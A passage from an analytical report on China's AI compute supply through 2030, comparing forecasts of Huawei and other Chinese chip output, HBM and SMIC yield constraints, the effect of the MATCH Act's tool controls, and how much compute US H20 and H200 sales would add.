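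Huawei first promised the 960 for the end of 2027. In September 2026 it moved the training version forward by three quarters but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An earlier launch doesn't by itself mean more compute. The 960 is due to carry 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, for about twice the arithmetic performance. As long as memory limits production, each gigabyte used in a 960 therefore provides about a third less H100e than one used in the smaller 950DT. The new memory also requires bonding whole wafers together, which may lower yields.

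In late 2026 the HBM ramp still looked uncertain. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, the type used in the H200, to several chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year, but only 20 to 30% of its stacks worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, a leading Korean maker. XMC had been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, with no confirmed output. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs would require about 960,000 working stacks from these two companies, not counting packaging losses. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki, a weak source, gives a production goal of only about 100,000 for the 950DT.

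A delay in Chinese HBM would have little effect on the 2026 total. If none arrived in time, Huawei's output would fall from 880,000 to 760,000 H100e. A delay would affect the 2028 projection much more, because it includes only chips with Chinese HBM. However, that projection excludes any successor to the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no such successor, but given sales of 750,000 units of the 950PR in a year, Huawei might well reconsider if HBM stayed scarce.

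### Why the forecasts differ

In his December 2025 projection, McGuire assumes the number of chips rather than deriving it from the supply of memory. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 910Cs in 2025, 1 million chips in 2026 (half 910Cs and half 950s), and 2 million 950s in 2027. The high case doubles each number. The table converts both cases at 0.8 H100e per 910C and 0.5 per 950.

| Huawei's output in H100e | McGuire, median | McGuire, high | Epoch AI, all memory | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only |
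|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 320,000 | 640,000 | 530,000 | |
| 2026 | 650,000 | 1.3 million | 880,000 | 120,000 |
| 2027 | 1 million | 2 million | | |
| 2028 | | | | just under 1 million |

McGuire thought his high case was very aggressive. He described its 2025 figure of 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, and cited a SemiAnalysis figure of 200,000 to 300,000. But three months earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated 2025 output at 805,000. Its lower figure, 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, was for 2026 and counted only the chips that CXMT could supply with memory. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now about 800,000, so McGuire's upper bound for that year was close to what Huawei probably made.

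His forecast of two million 950s in 2027 may be too high. They would provide as much compute as all the chips Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2028. With its stockpile of foreign HBM gone, Huawei could make that many in 2027 only if CXMT increased HBM production much faster than expected, or if most of the chips used slower memory.

Despite these differences, McGuire arrives at similar shares because he also expects more from Nvidia. Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 in his high case, and to 1% by 2027 in his median case. He assumes that Nvidia raises its chip production by half each year, to about 10 million chips in 2027, and moves most of that production to a new generation every year. His percentages imply that Nvidia will produce very roughly 100 million H100e in 2027, which is about what Epoch AI projects for 2028. Applying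 his 1 to 2% to a different forecast for Nvidia will therefore give the wrong number of Chinese chips.

The Institute for Progress gave a lower estimate in December 2025, putting China's output at 1 to 4% of US production for that year and 1 to 2% for 2026, provided the United States and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking tools. The Hudson Institute gives the underlying figures for 2026 as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States. At 3.8 H100e per B300-equivalent, the US figure is about 26 million H100e and Huawei's is 240,000 to 610,000, well below Epoch AI's 880,000.

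Slower memory probably explains most of the gap. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on China's capacity to make logic dies and HBM, a method that doesn't easily account for a chip that needs no HBM. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 505,000 H100e, well within the institute's range. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory in 2025 and judged it unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei still used it in the 950PR, which is designed for the first stage of answering a query, when the model processes the user's input and bandwidth matters less.

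Huawei's plans changed over the same period. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI estimates a lower 910C figure, 430,000, and all the growth beyond the earlier plan comes from the 950.

### How much the other chipmakers add

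Most of these projections use Huawei to represent all of China. The other Chinese designers make weak chips, but their contribution is not negligible. Jordan Schneider, the host, suggested that one could round it down to zero in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with McGuire.

Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips for 2026 is the most useful forecast. McGuire calculates that 300,000 of its best chips would have 12% of the computing power of 800,000 910Cs, or roughly a quarter of an H100 per Cambricon chip. If Cambricon met its target with those chips, it would add about 130,000 H100e.

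For chipmakers other than Huawei and Cambricon, such as Alibaba and Baidu, 2025 shipments are a better guide than any forecast for 2026. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, including 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, according to Tom's Hardware. Subtracting Huawei's and Cambricon's chips leaves about 730,000. Alibaba's chips average only about 0.15 H100e each, based on ChinaTalk's count of China's existing stock. If the other companies' chips are similar and the group only repeats its 2025 volumes, it would add about 110,000 H100e.

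Adding Cambricon brings the total for designers other than Huawei to about 240,000 H100e in 2026, a little over a quarter of Huawei's output. The total would be nearly the same, 220,000, if Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes. The allowance for these designers should grow over time, because Epoch AI expects their share of CXMT's memory to rise from 25% in 2026 to 35% in 2028 as Huawei's share falls.

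Adding these companies does not narrow the gap with the United States, because it also has producers other than Nvidia. McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025. Huawei's ratio to Nvidia is therefore a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, estimate of China's ratio to the United States. But Huawei's output alone understates how many chips China adds by a fifth or more.

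### A baseline without American chips

The table combines these estimates into a rough path for China's owned stock. It also assumes that Huawei's output of chips with slower memory stays at its 2026 level, that smuggling of both HBM and finished chips stops after 2026, and that other chipmakers' output grows from a quarter of Huawei's to a third. The 2027 figure for Chinese HBM is interpolated from CXMT's planned wafer starts.

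| H100e | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 500,000 | 950,000 |
| Huawei, slower memory | 375,000 | 375,000 | 375,000 |
| Huawei, foreign HBM | 385,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 220,000 | 250,000 | 440,000 |
| **Annual additions** | **1.1 million** | **1.1 million** | **1.8 million** |
| **Owned stock at year's end** | **2.9 million** | **4.0 million** | **5.8 million** |

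The stock starts from 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, including chips already smuggled in, and the table ignores retirements. Additions barely grow in 2027 because the new Chinese HBM does little more than replace the foreign stockpile. If Huawei also stopped using slower memory after 2026, its output would fall that year and the stock would reach only about 5 million by the end of 2028. A one-year delay in CXMT's ramp would have a similar effect, removing about 800,000 H100e of Huawei's chips from the total for 2027 and 2028.

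## What would a breakthrough in memory or yield, or tighter tool controls, change by 2030?

If Chinese memory production grows as fast as in the more optimistic forecasts, Huawei could make 6 to 18 million H100e in 2030, up from just under 1 million in 2028. Even the top of that range is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Tighter controls on chipmaking tools would have a limited effect before 2029, but by 2030 they could prevent most of this growth. Congress was close to passing such controls in early December 2026. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many chips China would lose as a result, so any figure has to be a rough calculation.

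### Why more memory does not close the gap

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two factors: how much usable HBM each company gets, and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total computing power produced. The comparison covers only the Ascend chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
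|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9.1× |
| **Total compute** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

The memory gap between Huawei and Nvidia shrinks by a factor of nearly seven in two years, but the gap in total compute only halves because Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte more than triples. Even with as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2028, Huawei would produce only about a ninth as much compute.

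The change is partly due to Huawei's designs, because the Ascend 960, its main chip for 2028, provides a third less compute per gigabyte of memory than the smaller 950DT. If Huawei put all its 2028 memory into chips with the 950DT's ratio of compute to memory, it could make about 1.4 million H100e. That would take more logic dies per gigabyte, and Epoch AI warns that this could move the bottleneck from memory to SMIC's factories.

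The ninefold figure is also uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in 2028, will have 256 gigabytes. Early reports put the figure at a terabyte, but memory is now so scarce that Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes. With a terabyte and the same processor, each gigabyte would support a quarter as much compute as Epoch AI assumes, and Nvidia's memory supply would be enough for far fewer chips.

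### How much memory could China make in 2030?

HBM is made by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. A company like CXMT can so make more HBM by producing more DRAM wafers or by using a larger share of them for HBM. Epoch AI expects both. HBM takes up about 9% of CXMT's DRAM wafers in 2026 and, on the current trend, would take up about 30% in 2030.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Chinese memory makers together reach 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even if Nvidia stopped growing in 2028, it would still make about seven times as much as Huawei.

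Two million wafers is a generous assumption. The highest estimate of China's total capacity that Epoch AI cites is 1.4 million, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million H100e, all else equal. If CXMT triples its capacity, as analysts expect, it alone might have about 1 million, enough for 6 to 9 million H100e. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that CXMT would reach only 490,000 by 2030, but SemiAnalysis's newer figures imply that CXMT will reach that level two years earlier.

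The scenario also depends on the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only this chip in 2030, that each generation doubles the performance of the last, and that the 980 has 384 gigabytes of memory. The 980 would then be worth about four H100e and have three times as much compute per gigabyte as the 960. The better chip therefore accounts for a roughly threefold increase between 2028 and 2030, and the growth in memory accounts for the remaining four- to sixfold increase. If the 980 were no faster than its predecessor, the 970, Huawei's output in the most optimistic case would fall to 6 to 9 million H100e.

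### Foreign HBM and slower memory

Smuggling could supply memory sooner. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Together, the two sources would give Huawei 11 times its baseline memory, or about as much as Nvidia. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI itself calls smuggling on this scale implausible. The memory would cost over $40 billion, even at a low price of $15 a gigabyte. Since output rises in proportion to the memory, each $1 billion of smuggled HBM would let Huawei make up to about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is far smaller, at 40,000 H100e from memory smuggled that year.

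Lifting the US controls on HBM would probably matter more than any realistic amount of smuggling. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Beijing had asked for this in trade talks, but not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. At the time, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM, but over 5 million with enough memory for all the logic dies China could produce. Five million 910Cs equal about 4 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from all sources.

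Huawei could also build more chips like the 950PR, which uses slower memory that is much easier to obtain. It would need to make 1.9 million of them in 2028, two and a half times its plan for 2026, to match its expected output from Chinese HBM. But low bandwidth limits the work such chips do well. Epoch AI notes that new model designs or better software could reduce the need for bandwidth, but this would also help Nvidia, which is short of HBM too.

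### When logic dies become the limit

Until at least 2028, better yields at SMIC would probably add few chips, because SMIC can already make more logic dies than Huawei has memory for. Better yields would add more chips if memory became plentiful.

If defects are spread evenly, the fall in yield with die area follows a simple formula:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI's phone-chip example, with a 70% yield at 137 square millimetres, implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that defect rate, and half of it, to the dies in Huawei's AI chips. Each finished chip uses two of them.

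| | Ascend 910C (665 mm² dies) | Ascend 950 (400 mm² dies) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| H100e per wafer | 6 | 13 |
| Yield at 0.13 defects per cm² | 42% | 59% |
| H100e per wafer | 13 | 21 |

The 950 is a weaker chip than the 910C, but at the higher defect rate its smaller dies give more than twice as much compute per wafer. This advantage shrinks as SMIC lowers its defect rate, because large dies benefit more from the improvement.

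SMIC doesn't publish its yields. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that they are below 50% at 7 nanometres, compared with 90% at TSMC. In Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders put the yield from making advanced chips with older lithography machines at about 40%, half the usual figure. That is close to the 35% in the table, though the article doesn't specify which chips the estimate covers.

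At a 40% yield, a wafer would produce enough Ascend 950s to provide about 14 H100e. Huawei would then need fewer than 6,000 wafers a month to make all the Ascends it could equip with Chinese HBM in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, so doubling the yield would just leave Huawei with more spare dies.

The larger scenarios would need far more wafers. With ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic supply, Huawei would need roughly 64,000 wafers a month in 2028. The 2030 case of 12 to 18 million H100e would need about 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month, even with the 20% increase in transistor density that Epoch AI expects from SMIC's next process. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips. A yield of 80% would halve the number of wafers required, and could determine whether Huawei can make enough chips to use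 all that memory.

These wafer counts are rough. Better chip designs could get more compute out of the same silicon, and Huawei is building its own factories. SemiAnalysis cites reporting that the factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's as early as 2026. But Epoch AI's 2030 estimate leaves out the supply of logic dies, so memory alone might not be enough to reach it.

CXMT's memory yields are also low, at 20–30% for HBM stacks compared with SK Hynix's 70%. Matching SK Hynix could nearly triple the number of stacks CXMT gets from the same wafers. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 already includes some improvement in Chinese yields, so only part of this gain would add to the forecast.

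### Stacked logic

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's partly because SMIC lacks machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. It has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times. SMIC could pack transistors more densely by adding exposures, but each one slows production and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

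Huawei plans to get around this with LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more layers of silicon and bonds them face to face. More transistors fit into the same area, and signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. Huawei says its first folded phone chip, due in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. It also claims 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that these gains come from different settings, so users can't have both at once.

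An AI chip is much harder to fold into a stack than a phone chip. A phone chip might draw 10 watts and an Ascend several hundred, and heat is harder to remove from a stack. Both layers also have to work. If 70% of phone dies work, 49% of two-layer stacks made from untested dies will have two good layers. For 800-square-millimetre dies with the same defect rate per unit area, the share is between 1 and 2%, before any bonding failures. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones. Epoch AI lists the machines that do this as free of export controls.

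Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in Ascend chips until the 990 in 2030. Even if it keeps to that schedule, one year of early production would add little to China's compute stock by the end of 2030. Nvidia is also likely to start stacking logic two years earlier, with its Feynman generation, on a much denser process. Epoch AI therefore expects Nvidia's lead in transistors per unit of area to grow from twofold to nearly fourfold.

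### Who expects faster progress

The consultancy Futurum, one of the most optimistic forecasters of Chinese chipmaking, predicts in *Escape Velocity* (2026) that SMIC will make 5-nanometre chips at production yields by the end of 2027 and that CXMT will make HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, by 2028. It thinks US export controls would no longer hold back Chinese AI after that. In support, it cites an April 2026 interview in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that Chinese manufacturers would advance beyond 7 nanometres. Huang had a commercial reason to say this, because he was arguing for the right to sell chips in China. Futurum partly acknowledges this by calling him the man with the most to lose.

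Futurum and Epoch AI have similar views on memory technology but differ mainly on what would follow from it. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's plans for the Ascend 970 that Huawei expects Chinese memory to be somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. Futurum asks when Chinese chips will be good enough and relies heavily on revenue, such as the twentyfold growth in CXMT's quarterly sales between early 2023 and late 2025. That growth came overwhelmingly from ordinary memory. The ability to make HBM4 is also weak evidence of how many stacks CXMT can produce, and in November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making even older HBM in volume.

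Some supporters of tighter controls also rate Chinese chipmaking highly. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) say China's DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. They want the US and its allies to restrict machines by technical performance, deny licenses by default for lithography exports to anywhere in China, and limit the servicing of machines already there.

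Futurum concedes that a joint cutoff by the United States and its allies that included DUV machines could delay China's progress past 2030. In May 2026, it saw no political coalition for such a cutoff. By December, Congress seemed likely to pass a bill that included most of the idea.

### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill with the act included, and the White House could press for changes.

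The bill's main target is immersion DUV lithography machines, which use a film of water to sharpen the image. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them. The Netherlands already withholds the best models from China, but in 2025 SemiAnalysis noted that Chinese firms, including some SMIC factories, could still buy an older model capable of making 7-nanometre chips. The bill would ban sales throughout China, so SMIC could no longer buy machines for an older factory and move them to an advanced one, as TrendForce explains. It also names Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC and the chip manufacturer Hua Hong, and would restrict all their factories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve very deep, narrow holes.

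Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. Washington could extend this by up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). After that, the Commerce Department would impose the restrictions itself on foreign tools that rely on American technology. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the full extension.

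That leaves months for stockpiling. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese firms have used earlier gaps between American and allied controls to rush in years' worth of equipment, and CXMT stockpiled years of tools in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as three years earlier.

Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein came closest to estimating the effect, though they gave no number of wafers or chips. They thought the original bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

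The effect of a freeze would depend on which factories it affected. If SMIC stayed at the 60,000 advanced wafers a month forecast for 2026, it could still make dies for about 12 million H100e a year on its next process, assuming a 40% yield and no other customers. That is far more than Huawei could use in 2028. A freeze at CXMT would matter more. If its HBM production stopped growing at 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, Huawei would lose nearly 500,000 H100e in 2028, about half of its expected output from Chinese HBM. The loss would be much larger by 2030.

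| CXMT after 2026 | HBM wafers a month, end of 2030 | Huawei's output in 2030 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM capacity triples, 30% used for HBM | 300,000 | 6–9 million |
| DRAM capacity frozen, share used for HBM still rises to 30% | 105,000 | 2–4 million |
| DRAM and HBM capacity both frozen | 30,000 | about 1 million |

These figures scale Epoch AI's 2030 calculation and keep its optimistic assumptions about the Ascend 980. They exclude other memory makers. They probably overstate what the bill could achieve, because it would take effect only in mid-2027 and CXMT has its stockpile.

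The second row shows the limits of controlling lithography alone. CXMT can make more HBM from its existing DRAM lines if it has the tools to drill and fill the vertical connections between the stacked dies. According to SemiAnalysis, it could still buy leading versions of these tools from Japanese suppliers in 2025. SemiAnalysis thought well-designed sanctions could slow the conversion of DRAM lines to HBM "massively" but gave no estimate in the published part of its analysis. The bill's restrictions on CXMT could cut off this equipment if Japan cooperated or Washington enforced them against Japanese firms.

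### What happens if servicing stops

A ban on new machines would leave existing ones running, but restrictions on servicing could in principle also reduce current output. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. US rules already bar American toolmakers from doing this at advanced factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without that support.

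ChinaTalk itself doubts it. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could go on doing the same work for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace, especially the light-source lasers for DUV machines, though Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply them. Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography tools are much further behind. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine but that such tools take years to become commercially viable. ChinaTalk thinks that losing the use of ASML's machines could halt advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

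The final version of the bill makes this less likely. Eastland reports that companies would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how many licences the Commerce Department granted and whether it was willing to confront the Netherlands, which opposes the bill.

Even in the worst case for China, its supply of chips would take time to fall. If servicing stopped at the end of August 2027 and the last machines failed a year later, SMIC and CXMT would still have wafers in progress. Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip, so the last chips would be finished at about the end of January 2029. JP Morgan estimates eight months for Ascend logic wafers, which would move that date to the spring.

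## How much compute would sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 add?

If Nvidia sold China as many H200s as the January 2026 rule allows, those sales would add about 0.8 to 1 million H100e to China's stock, nearly as much as all Chinese chipmakers together are likely to produce in 2026. The rule caps cumulative sales, so this would be a one-time gain. Without a cap, sales could add 2 million H100e or more in a single year. H20 sales would add much less. These figures are for sales the rules would permit, which differ from actual deliveries because Chinese regulators held up large imports in 2026.

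### What each chip contributes

An H200 has 6.7 times the processing power of an H20, whether measured by 8-bit speed or by TPP. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the ratio at 13 because it uses a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200, exactly twice the usual figure. Nvidia advertises that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but the comparison uses the H20's speed without skipping.

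The H200 also offers more arithmetic performance per dollar than the H20. The Institute for Progress assumes an H20 price of $11,500, which works out to about $77,000 per H100e. Nvidia has reportedly offered Chinese companies the H200, which is equivalent to about one H100e, for about $27,000.

The H20 is much better at running finished models than its H100e value implies. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes that it outperforms the H100 at this work. Nvidia made about a million H20s in 2024. Another million H20s would count as only 150,000 H100e, but they could serve users at least as well as a million H100s on suitable workloads.

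How the H200 compares with newer American chips is more contentious. Nvidia has claimed that its Blackwell systems run models 30 times faster than the H200. The Institute for Progress breaks that number down:

- A factor of 2 comes from running the Blackwells in FP4 and the H200 in FP8.
- A factor of 3.5 comes from comparing 72 tightly linked Blackwells with H200s linked in groups of eight.
- A factor of 2.5 disappears once the H200's lower price is taken into account.

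Together these three adjustments explain a factor of about 18, leaving Blackwells only 1.7 times as cost-effective as H200s. The networking adjustment is the weakest of the three because it assumes that Chinese companies could link H200s in much larger groups, and Nvidia no longer appears to sell the equipment for that. Without this adjustment, Blackwells would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective for the large models that most need fast links.

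The think tank estimates that an H200 cluster for training costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same FP8 performance. Based on the think tank's server specifications, the H200s would also use about 50% more electricity, though power is one of the few inputs China has in abundance.

### What the January rule allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore can't use the rule to sell a new chip designed for China. The performance limit is just under 21,000 TPP, according to JD Supra. The H200, at about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The B30A is over the limit, at a reported 30,000.

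A seller has to meet several other conditions to have its application considered case by case:

- Total shipments of a product to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States.
- The exports must not delay any American order for the seller's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
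- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that there must be safeguards on remote access.

The chips must also be exported from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that officials still presume denial for exports of the same chips from other countries. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore be shipped to the United States first. A 25% import tariff on the H200 and MI325X, announced the day after the rule, appears to be how the US government collects its share of the sales.

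The size of the cap depends on how many H200s American customers have bought, which Nvidia doesn't publish. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumes that about half were H200s and that three quarters of those went to the United States. Half of those US sales is 787,500 chips. AMD could add about 30,000 MI325Xs. Since US sales may have been higher, the think tank puts the ceiling at about one million.

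IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates the cap at 890,000 H200s. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate of around 2 million US sales, which would imply a cap of one million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) gives a much higher figure, warning that the rule could allow 2 million. That would require US sales of 4 million H200s, nearly as many as all the H100s and H200s Nvidia has sold worldwide.

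The cap is unlikely to rise much. It is based on shipments from a product's American launch until the date of the licence application, and American buyers have moved on to Blackwells. Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. A projection that adds 900,000 H200s every year until 2030 would therefore overstate how many the rule allows.

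### What unlimited sales would do

The Institute for Progress has modelled much larger sales, first of the B30A in October 2025 and then of the H200 in December. Its measure is the compute that American buyers get from chips made in 2026, divided by the compute that China gets from them. The October results follow a simple formula, reconstructed here from the think tank's description:

US advantage = 0.75 × U × (1 − s) / (C + s × U)

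U is planned US output, 6.89 million B300-equivalents, and s is the share of it that goes to China. C is China's own output, 167,000 B300-equivalents. This is the average of two Huawei forecasts, plus 50% for other Chinese designers. The factor of 0.75 is there because a quarter of the remaining chips go to America's partners. This version assumes that chipmakers can't expand production, so China's purchases reduce everyone else's. If they can make extra chips for China, the factor (1 − s) drops out.

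The formula reproduces all nine of the Institute for Progress' scenarios for the B30A:

| What China obtains | Share of planned US output | H100e by TPP | US advantage if output can expand | US advantage if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 31× | 31× |
| Smuggled chips only | 4% | 1 million | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| 26% of Nvidia's chips | 16% | 4.3 million | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| 45% of Nvidia's chips | 28% | 7.4 million | 2.4× | 1.7× |
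| 45% of all US companies' chips | 45% | 11.8 million | 1.6× | China leads by 1.1× |

The smuggling share comes from an estimate for 2024. The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is less well supported. It is based on China's stockpiling of chipmaking tools in 2024, when several foreign toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue there. In the last row, Google and Amazon also sell their chips to China, although they normally rent them out.

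The smallest sales case is the most plausible. It would cost Chinese buyers about $51 billion at the reported price of $22,500 per chip, while the next smallest would cost $88 billion. TechInsights estimates unconstrained Chinese demand after the H200 decision at $40 billion to $50 billion. A Chinese lead would require much more money, and American companies that are short of chips would have to sell nearly half of them to China.

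The think tank's headline comparison, in which the advantage falls from 31 times to less than 4, also overstates the effect of the sales. The think tank gets 31 by assuming a ban that nobody evades. With its own estimate of smuggling, the advantage would be under 12 even if Washington approved no sales.

### The H200 scenarios, in 8 bits and 4 bits

For the H200, the Institute for Progress uses the same nine scenarios but changes three assumptions. First, it assumes Chinese buyers spend as much as in the B30A cases but get only 70% as much compute, because the H200 is less cost-effective for training. Second, Beijing contributes up to $15 billion in subsidies, which isn't enough to make up the shortfall in compute. Third, China continues to smuggle Blackwells, because the chips it can buy legally are no longer equivalent to the best ones.

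On these assumptions, unlimited sales would total about 2 million H200s in the smallest case, 3.5 million in the middle one and the equivalent of 5.5 million in the largest. The low end has support from outside the model, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026.

The think tank gives each result twice, once with Blackwells running in FP8 and once in FP4, where they are three times as fast. It assumes about 70% of US-made compute can benefit from FP4. Neither the H200 nor Huawei's chips can calculate in FP4, so the only chips in China that benefit are smuggled Blackwells.

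The published text gives two ranges for the US advantage, 4.0 to 1.3 times under unlimited sales and 6.7 to 2.1 times, and describes both as cases in which American companies use FP4. The higher range must be the FP4 one, because faster Blackwells help the United States far more than China. Recalculating the smallest sales case from the think tank's inputs confirms this, giving about 3.9 times in FP8 and 6.5 times in FP4. The summary's range of 6.7 to 1.2 times combines the two formats, and its lower end differs slightly from the 1.3 in the main text.

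The table adds two cases that the think tank did not publish, calculated from the same inputs. Both assume that China smuggles 4% of US output and that chipmakers can expand.

| US advantage in compute made in 2026 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21× | 49× |
| No sales, with smuggling (calculated) | 10× | 11× |
| 890,000 H200s, with smuggling (calculated) | 6× | 8.5× |
| Unlimited H200 sales, smallest case | 4.0× | 6.7× |
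| Unlimited H200 sales, largest case | 1.3× | 2.1× |

The FP8 column is probably more accurate for 2026, since most training did not yet use 4 bits. When running a model, an H200 can store it in 4 bits to save bandwidth and calculate in 8 bits, which gives much of the benefit of calculating in 4 bits.

China's own output may be higher than the think tank assumed. The think tank's figure is equivalent to about 630,000 H100e, compared with 1.1 million in the baseline without American chips. Using the higher figure lowers the FP8 advantage without sales or smuggling from 21 times to about 12 times. In the smallest case of unlimited sales, the advantage falls only from 4.0 times to about 3.4 times, because most of China's new compute would come from American chips.

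All of these ratios are for compute added in one year. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) instead presents the think tank's results as a fall in America's lead in installed compute, from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. The installed lead would shrink more slowly because it also depends on chips from earlier years.

### How much the stock would grow

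Without new American chips, China would own about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2026. The table shows how much each volume of sales would add to that total if all the chips arrived during the year.

| Sales in 2026 | H100e added | Owned stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 3.1 million |
| H200s up to the January cap | 0.8–1 million | 3.7–3.9 million |
| Unlimited H200s, smallest case | 2 million | 4.9 million |
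| McGuire's case | 3 million | 5.9 million |
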